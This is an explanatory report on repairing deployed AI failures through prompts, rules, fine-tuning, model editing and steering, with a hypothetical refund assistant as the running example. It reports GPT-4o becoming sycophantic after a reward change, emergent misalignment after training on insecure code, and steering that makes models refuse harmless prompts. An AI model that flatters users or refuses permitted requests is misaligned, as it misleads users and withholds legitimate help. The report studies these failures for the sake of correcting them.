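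In another test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 changes that they had also checked with hand-written rules. The model and the rules gave different results for 77. In 30 of these cases, the model got a fact wrong, for instance by treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as past the 24-hour cancellation period. The rules were wrong in three. Another 43 depended on interpretation, such as whether one confirmation covered several changes, and one remained unresolved. The shop should therefore use code to check dates and sums, and a policy-reading classifier for questions about what a message means.

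### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

When nobody can write a reliable rule for a failure, an operator can withdraw the system from the places where it fails. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On November 5, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, quotes the DMV's finding that "Waymo's driverless freeway operations pose an imminent hazard to public safety".

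The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said it did this to "evaluate our performance" and that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide over half a million rides a week, and it continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

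The restriction depends on whether the road is a freeway, which is easier to check than what the cars had failed to recognise, a closed work zone. It also stops every freeway ride that would have gone well. A restriction can be more precise when officials know where the danger is. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones around public safety incidents, which driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside.

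This failure occurred despite good average performance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but that average is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

A pause also doesn't repair anything by itself. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars entered work zones again. Before lifting the new restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

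The refund shop could withdraw its assistant from the new line in the same way, but staff would then spend at least 100 hours a day on the line, mostly on conversations that the assistant would have handled correctly. That may be worth doing while the shop knows only that the new line is failing. Once triage identifies the return window as the main cause, handing only the late claims to staff would prevent 70% of the line's failures for less than a sixth of the work.

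## Repairing the weights

Some failures remain after engineers have corrected the prompt and added rules. The refund assistant misreads order records and refuses 200 valid claims a day. If explanations and examples in the prompt don't help, the shop can train the model to read the records correctly. However, the same weights help produce many different answers, so repairing one behaviour can damage others.

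### Fine-tuning on corrected failures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples of correct behaviour. For an input x and a correct reply y₁, …, y_T, it reduces the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next correct token. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and a token with 0.9 adds only 0.1. The optimiser changes the weights in many small steps. The learning rate controls the size of each step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it.

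Training only on corrected failures can teach a model the wrong behavior. If every example replaces a refusal with a payment, the model can reduce its loss by paying everyone. Engineers therefore add hard negatives, which resemble the failures but have a different correct answer, and also replay examples from earlier training. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) aims for the following mix when repairing a model that already has some task-specific training.

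| Examples | Share | A case for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected failures | 40–60% | A new-line order record that the assistant misread, with the correct payment |
| Hard negatives | 25–35% | A similar record where the return really is too late, with a refusal |
| Replay | 10–20% | A case about older products from the previous training data |

A set of 500 examples, half of them corrected failures, would need 250 misread records. Only 4% of conversations about the new line contain one, so staff would have to read about 6,250 random conversations to find them, which would take 312 hours. Reading only the refused claims would be faster.

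The shop should leave the late refunds out of this data. Training the assistant to refuse after 20 days while the retrieved policy text still allows 30 would teach it to ignore the policy.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA.

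If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Engineers can store this adapter separately and remove it if the repair fails. Even a small adapter can have a large effect on the model's answers, so it needs the same tests as any other repair.

### Pioneer Agent

Pioneer Agent automates the repair of small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the process:

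1. It reads live requests that a person, a program or an LLM judge has marked as passed or failed, along with the corrected answers.
2. It groups the failures by cause and labels each group "fixable" or "external". External causes include faulty prompts and ambiguous requests, which training cannot fix.
3. It writes new inputs for each fixable group and runs them on the live model to confirm the weakness.
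4. It builds the training data and trains two or three candidates, always starting from the original base model.
5. It accepts a candidate that scores at least 96% on the failures and breaks at most two cases from a sample that the old model handled correctly. It can lower the 96% target if training cannot fix the remaining failures.

Each candidate starts from the base model, so its behaviour depends on one dataset and not on a series of earlier repairs. This makes it easier to trace a new failure to the data.

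In one test, a model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. Of the 40 questions about flight status that it got wrong, it put 39 in the category "time", apparently because they began with "how long". The agent built 1,254 training examples, and the repaired model got 450 of the 453 failures right. It missorted one of 198 requests that the old model had sorted correctly. The repair took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

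The resulting 99.3% does not measure accuracy on new requests, because the training data included corrected versions of these same failures. At a rate of one broken request in 198, the new model would also break about 13 of the 2,546 requests that the old model had sorted correctly. When the agent added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors, the score fell to 98.5%, so the agent kept the earlier version.

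A second repair raised the F1 score for finding names in text from 0.345 to 0.810. The old model had produced 11,367 incorrect names and missed 1,890 real ones. But the agent also switched to a larger model and accepted only names that scored at least 0.99, so training alone may not explain the gain.

Atreja and colleagues also tested the agent on simulated logs with a growing share of harmful examples. One example changed "bought" to "didn't buy" in a mathematics problem but kept the answer that assumed a purchase. Retraining Qwen3 8B on everything lowered its accuracy on such logs from 71.6% to 64.7%, while the accuracy of the agent's version rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. The comparison favours the agent because it could keep its old model when a new one did worse. In a separate test where every example had a correct label, accuracy was 64.4% after retraining on everything, 71.2% after retraining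 on only clean data and 72.2% with the agent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out bad examples.

### How engineers measure forgetting

A model that learns a new task may lose older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measure it with two differences:

gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy before,

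retention = average accuracy on other tasks after training − accuracy before.

A negative retention score means the model has forgotten something. The other tasks cover nine areas, including programming, mathematics, general knowledge and the refusal of harmful requests. An average can hide a serious loss, since an 18-point fall in one area lowers it by only two points. The shop should therefore also check each area separately and add its own regression tests.

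*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies forgetting in a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, even though the model could represent both. Replay, which adds old data to the training set, prevents this.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The study trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with different settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on six other benchmarks, while SFT caused substantial losses, especially when the new task was mathematics.

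They explain the difference by how far training moves the model from its original answers. With π₀ as the original model and π as the trained one, they measure this distance on inputs x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)].

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already produces sometimes, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning may train the model on answers it would almost never have produced.

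Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small image classifier. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label, and likewise for odd digits. They plotted how much the model forgot an older task, recognising clothes, against the KL divergence, and SFT and reinforcement learning followed the same curve (R² = 0.96). When they used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers the model learns from, not on the training method itself.

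The evidence is weaker for language models, where the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71 and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. That paper did find less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning caused a negligible loss in the ability to follow instructions.

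Joshi and colleagues object that much of the forgetting comes from badly chosen training settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use twice with the same SFT method. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, about one of its 97 test questions, but 9.27 points higher on the other tasks. In another experiment, a gentler version of SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning with almost no forgetting.

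These results weaken the case against SFT but do not settle the dispute, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings. Engineers can choose the version with the highest sum of gain and retention, or set a limit on forgetting and choose the version with the largest gain within that limit. A version that gains 12 points and loses 9 elsewhere is usually a worse repair than one that gains 11 and loses nothing.

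### The goblin case

Training can also spread a new behaviour to unrelated situations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

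The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response there as elsewhere.

The prompt was only part of the explanation. OpenAI used its programming agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin".

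Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs containing the words became examples for later supervised training, which strengthened the habit. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. An investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

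OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

Narrow training can cause worse problems than a verbal habit. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

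The shop could cause a similar problem by using customer ratings as a reward. Customers may rate wrong refunds highly, so the assistant could learn to overpay, even on products not included in training.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing is meant to change one fact or behaviour without a full round of training. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. For example, an engineer might use it to change a model's completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English".

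ROME first looks for the place in the network that most affects the answer. It adds noise to the name, then restores the original activations one at a time to see which of them bring the old answer back. This usually points to the last token of the name, "Darrieux", in one of the middle layers. Three quantities describe the edit there:

- W is the weight matrix to change.
- k is the vector that enters W when the model processes "Darrieux".
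- m is an output vector that would make the model answer "English". Engineers find it by gradient descent.

ROME then replaces W with

W* = W + (m − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The term m − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. Multiplying W* by k gives exactly m. Of all matrices with this property, W* changes the outputs for ordinary text the least, measured by the average squared change. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is why mathematicians call it rank-one.

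For example, let k be (1, 1), and let C be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25. The input (1, 1) gets the full change, (1, 0) gets 0.25/1.25 = 20% of it, and (0, 1) gets 80%. The edit has less effect in the first direction because ordinary text uses that direction more.

*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three standard measures of success. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model now answers as intended, generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those questions, and locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same.

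### The dispute over model editing

Early tests of editing reported nearly perfect results. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests under more realistic conditions, using questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. They applied each edit separately to the original model.

| Method | Success in the usual test | Success in the realistic test |
|---|---|---|
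| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT (extends ROME to many edits at once) | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the edit) | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE (stores edits in a copy of some weights) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE (stores edits in an added lookup table) | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The usual test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if the model wrote different ones. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo", the test supplies "Horacio", and the model can still be marked correct for "Coppola". The test also cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer. This hid the fact that GRACE and WISE often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. Average success fell to about 10% after only 1,000 successive edits to the same model.

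Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, raise a more basic objection. They tested nine editing methods on four datasets and found that the edited models failed on simple negation. A model edited to say that Darrieux's mother language is English also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Editing it with the sentence "… is not English" produced the same answer. All the methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the edited fact was true or false.

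ROME's formula helps explain the problem. The model processes text from left to right, so the vector k at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Later layers could still distinguish the two sentences, but the edit does not train them to do so. The edit may therefore create little more than an association between a name and a word.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the collapse after many edits, at least for methods based on fine-tuning. Earlier studies trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole set several times. Switching to ordinary training, with no other change, raised FT-M's success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% for Mistral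 7B. Computing each training step from a batch of facts instead of one also did less damage to the models' general abilities.

The final method trains only a small part of the network, usually one matrix in a later layer. It made 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability, and it worked on a model with 72 billion parameters. But it has to keep the old edits and train on them again when new ones arrive, which makes it much closer to ordinary fine-tuning with replay than to ROME.

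This result shows that a model can absorb many corrections, but the tests covered the edited questions, paraphrases and general abilities, so they do not answer the objection about negation. An operator who edits a fact should also test its negation, a true-or-false version, and other questions about the same subject. For example, if the shop edited its model to connect the new line with "14 days", the assistant might also give that answer to a question about delivery times.

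### Adapting to unlabelled live data

Test-time adaptation changes a model using live inputs without correct answers. One method updates the averages in batch normalisation, a layer common in image classifiers. For an activation z, the layer computes

z′ = γ(z − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance stored during training, γ and β are learned weights, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an activation had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in training, but a new camera raises the mean to 140. A typical value of z − μ, divided by the standard deviation, is then 2 instead of 0. Computing μ and σ² again from the new images brings it back to 0.

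Another method, entropy minimisation, adjusts weights such as γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. It reduces the entropy of the class probabilities pᵢ, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, the same formula as for semantic entropy. For example, changing two class probabilities from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33. This helps if the model already gives the right class the highest probability, but otherwise it can make the model more confident in its error.

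Neither method suits the late-refund case. Language models usually normalise each token's activations separately, so they have no stored averages to update. Entropy minimisation would probably raise the probability that the assistant assigns to the old return window.

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation on image models with structural faults, such as weights that a conversion program had stored in the wrong order. It compares adaptation with an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 that could inspect and edit the weights. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered when the agent knew that a fault existed but not which one.

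| Fault | Entropy minimisation: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Agent: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels reversed | 18% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Image rotated by 90° | 8% | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Image filters flipped | 34% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored in the wrong order | 81% | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Noise in eight rows of a matrix | 101% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Entropy minimisation recovered little of the lost performance in most cases, with clear exceptions on ResNet-50. Adaptation also harmed models that had no fault. In image segmentation, entropy minimisation, new normalisation statistics and full fine-tuning lowered intact models' scores by 0.4 to 7 points. In object detection, new statistics lowered an intact model's average precision from 0.38 to about 0.12. These experiments show that an operator should rule out a fault in the data pipeline before adapting the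 model. Adaptation could still work on blurred or noisy photographs, where a change in activation statistics may be the real problem.

Across all the experiments, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 intact ones. It was less useful once the researchers knew which faults to expect, since a script they wrote afterwards repaired 30 of 48 models, nearly as many as the agent's 33. But on five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models, while the script repaired only four.

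In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when a language model chose repairs for small, deliberately damaged language models. On one damaged model, the chosen repairs reached 65.6% accuracy, while a fixed formula reached 66.2%.

### Changing activations at run time

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. In its simplest form, it replaces an activation vector h with

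h′ = h + av,

where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and a is the strength of the change. To make a model refuse harmful requests, engineers can compute v as its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of such repairs. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given real help with a harmful request. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variations of the request and ten harmless prompts that resembled it. Five of the harmless prompts kept the request's structure, and five reused its dangerous words, for instance to ask for general information.

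The table shows results for four steering methods. AST adds the refusal direction to the model's activations on every prompt, CAST adds it only when the activations match a certain pattern, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust its strength to the prompt. For each method, the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, the percentage of harmless prompts answered, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

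| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | – | 18.2 | 98.8 | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.5 | 65.8 | 94.8 | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.8 | 87.6 | 86.7 | −4.0 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.2 | 87.1 | 28.4 | −17.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.1 | 58.5 | 76.8 | −0.5 |

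With CAST, Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by 26 points. A general test can easily miss this kind of damage because few of its questions resemble the repaired failure. The harmless prompts in PatchBench were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so wrong refusals would probably be much rarer in ordinary traffic.

On Llama, AlphaSteer mainly refused harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful request, while AdaSteer also refused many that shared only its words. An operator who tests only one kind of similar prompt could therefore miss most of these refusals.

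## Choosing the layer and releasing the repair

Engineers can often repair the same failure by changing the prompt, a rule or the weights. The table compares how these three layers usually work.

| | Prompt | Rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Usually days or weeks |
| Reach to unseen variants | Good if the instruction is general and the model follows it | None beyond the condition in the rule | Good if the training examples are varied |
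| Side effects | Can change any answer | Can block good cases that meet the condition | Can change any answer, even on unrelated subjects |
| Ease of reversal | Restore the old text | Switch the rule off | Restore the old weights, if the operator kept them |
| Running cost | Extra tokens on every call | Almost none for code, but staff time for cases handed over | Usually none |
| Checking the result | Many varied conversations, each run several times | Exact tests of the condition, plus a replay of old conversations | The same tests as for a prompt, plus tests of unrelated abilities |

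### Prompts compared with rules

Few studies test repairs at two or more layers on the same failures, and these studies rely mainly on benchmarks, so their results are only a rough guide to a live service.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* covers all three layers. Agents had to count records through a service that sometimes ignored part of the request and returned a wrong number. The harness can detect this with extra queries, because the number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't must add up to the total. The table gives averages for seven open models when the service was faulty.

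| Repair | Wrong count | Correct count | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Prompt that urges caution | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% |
| Warning from the check, and a prompt that allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Rule that withholds a count that fails the check | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

With the warning, the share of wrong counts ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, while with the rule it was at most 4% for any model. The rule prevented errors mostly by giving no answer, but it did not reduce accuracy when the service worked. It did less well on six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after they had settled its design. On those faults, wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

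The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Phi-4-mini, on one kind of fault. The version trained to refuse doubtful counts gave wrong answers on 6.7% of tasks with other kinds of fault, compared with 45.3% for the version trained to work out the right count. Both versions still needed the warning from the harness.

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety instructions with guardrails on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service and email. The instructions changed six models' scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the guardrails raised them by 2.8 to 7.7 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails corrected 30 of 151 failures and turned 2 of 429 successes into failures. These guardrails used Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than plain code, to check each tool call. The same model had generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may have favoured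 the guardrails.

How a rule responds to a problem also matters. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), rewriting unsafe replies reduced their usefulness by 22.3%, while checks before tool calls had no measurable effect on the number of tasks completed.

### Changes around the model compared with changes to its weights

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to improve agents that repair security flaws in software. All the methods learned from the same 153 past flaws. The table gives the share of 200 new flaws that two open models repaired.

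| Change | Layer | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5% | 4.8% |
| EvoRepair: lessons from past repairs | Prompt | 50.5% | 6.0% |
| ContraFix: stored repair skills | Prompt | 64.3% | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | 57.5% | 4.5% |
| Direct edit of a few weights | Weights | 59.8% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement Building: new instructions, tools and limits | Prompt and rules | 77.7% | 40.8% |

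The larger model often repeated a command until it ran out of steps. Originally, 45% of its runs reached a limit before it submitted a repair. Reinforcement learning reduced this share to 35%, and the direct edit reduced it to 30%. Reinforcement Building reduced it to 0.5%, partly because a program interrupted the agent after three repeated commands.

The comparison depends on how long the training lasts. Reinforcement learning reached 57.5% after 384 practice runs and the same 77.7% after 1,408. Reinforcement Building learned from 190 runs, but that number excludes the runs that tested its proposals, at least 120 in a full round. For the smaller model, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing even after 3,584 runs, because the model rarely succeeded and so earned almost no rewards to learn from.

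Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, propose a way to choose whether to repair the harness or the weights. They distinguish process failures, such as loops and blocked tool calls, from content failures, where the agent delivers a poor answer. They improved the harness first, then trained the models on successful runs from the improved harness. These are the scores on travel-planning tasks that they had not used for either repair.

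| | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved harness | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Trained weights | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Combining the harness changes with training helped the smaller model more than either repair alone, while either was enough for the larger one. Training also reduced the larger model's content failures from 28% of runs to 5%, while the harness changes had not reduced them in either model. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend repairing process failures in the harness and content failures in the weights. However, the training data came from the improved harness, so the experiment doesn't show how well training would have worked without the harness changes.

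Training also could not replace missing information. On a web-browsing benchmark, much of the gain came from showing the agent its last two pages instead of one, and training on those runs did not reproduce the gain when the agent saw only one page. The refund assistant is a similar case because its policy text omits the return window.

*Aegis* (2025) recommends improving an agent's tools and environment before fine-tuning it, because these improvements take less work. They also raised an already fine-tuned model's success rate on new tasks by 8.8%.

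### Costs for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has three repairs to choose from. It can add an instruction to the prompt, send staff the 1,200 new-line conversations that its OOD detector flags, or retrain the assistant. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Per day | Prompt change | Rule | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | At once | At once | After ten days |
| New-line failures prevented | 60% of 400 = 240 | 240 | 85% of 400 = 340 |
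| Other conversations broken | 0.2% of 48,000 = 96 | 0 | 0.1% of 48,000 = 48 |
| Net reduction in failures | 144 | 240 | 292 |
| Failures left, out of 640 | 496 | 400 | 348 |
| Staff time | None | 60 hours | None |

The average new-line failure costs $42, based on the costs used earlier for wrong payments, wrong refusals and false announcements. The following results cover 30 days and exclude the cost of retraining. They assume that a newly broken conversation also costs $42 and that staff time costs $30 an hour.

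| Plan | Failures prevented | Staff hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change only | 4,320 | 0 | $181,440 |
| Rule only | 7,200 | 1,800 | $248,400 |
| Wait for retraining | 5,840 | 0 | $245,280 |
| Prompt change, then retrained model | 7,280 | 0 | $305,760 |
| Rule, then retrained model | 8,240 | 600 | $328,080 |

The shop's best plan is to use the rule for ten days, then switch to the retrained model and remove the rule. Only 3% of new-line conversations would still fail after the switch, so keeping the rule would mean spending $1,800 a day on staff work to prevent 36 failures worth $1,512 in total.

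Adding the prompt change to the rule would not reduce the total number of failures. The rule leaves 160 new-line failures, and the prompt change would prevent 96 of them but break 96 other conversations.

Small changes in the figures would alter the plan:

- If staff needed more than about seven minutes per conversation instead of three, the prompt change would be the better first step.
- The same is true if the prompt change broke fewer than about 0.09% of other conversations. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take over 3,000 conversations without a new failure.
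- If retraining broke 0.3% of other conversations instead of 0.1%, it would save slightly less than the rule.
- Retraining saves about $4,000 a day more than the rule. If it cost $40,000, it would need ten days of use to pay for itself, so it would make little sense for a product that the shop will soon stop selling.

The shop can also limit where a repair applies. If a program added the new instruction only to conversations about the new line, it would prevent the 96 broken conversations. The prompt change and the rule together would then save $12,312 a day, slightly more than the retrained model's $12,264. Using the retrained model only for the new line would save $14,280 a day, but the shop would have to run two models. The shop could also use the more precise rule that hands only the late claims to staff.

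### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI repaired a much larger service, ChatGPT, in stages after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. Rewards had encouraged unintended behaviour, as they later did with the goblin habit.

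The usual tests did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

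Some expert testers had doubts, though accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI says the testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says the Model Behavior team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

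OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. Willison (2025) compared the two versions. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, OpenAI started a full rollback to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

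To prevent a repeat, OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early.

A smaller first group would probably not have prevented the incident, because the A/B test already used a small group and those users liked the model. The company needed a test for the harm itself. The refund shop would have the same problem if it judged a new version by customer ratings.

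### Counting newly broken cases

A better average can hide new failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = cases right before and wrong now / all cases.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this by the new version's error rate, which gives the share of current errors that the old version would have avoided. That share is 19% for the shop's prompt change (96 of 496 failures) and 14% for retraining (48 of 348).

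Two repairs with similar gains can differ widely in how many previously solved tasks they break. On the larger Gemma model, Reinforcement Building solved 47 tasks that the original agent had failed, but failed 11 that the original had solved. ContraFix gained 39 tasks and lost 34. These counts imply smaller net gains than the success rates do, so the study probably combined repeated runs differently for the two measures, and some of the losses may be due to chance.

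Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested ways to identify negative flips during use. In one such flip, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. They tried the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in token probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update. The evidence on code is thin because one of the two code benchmarks had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

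They also tried sending high-risk cases back to the old model. The shop could do this too, but it would have to keep both versions running, and some of the signals require running both on every case.

### Shadow runs, small groups and stopping rules

Tests before release should use the model that customers will get. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) warns that a repair that works with a stronger model may fail with the deployed one. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), changes to the harness improved the model they were designed for by 18.4%, but improved four other models by only 5.5% to 9.5%.

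The next step is a shadow run. The new version receives a copy of each live conversation, but customers see only the old version's replies, and the new version's payments go to a sandbox. In a shadow run of 10,000 conversations about older products, the prompt change would break about 20. If the two versions made different payment decisions in 1% of the conversations, staff could read those 100 in five hours. They should also read a random sample, because false announcements and rude replies may not affect the payment.

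Finding the same side effect by comparing two groups of customers would take far more work. The failure rate on older products would rise from 0.5% to 0.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level, staff would have to label about 23,000 conversations in each group, which would take over 2,300 hours.

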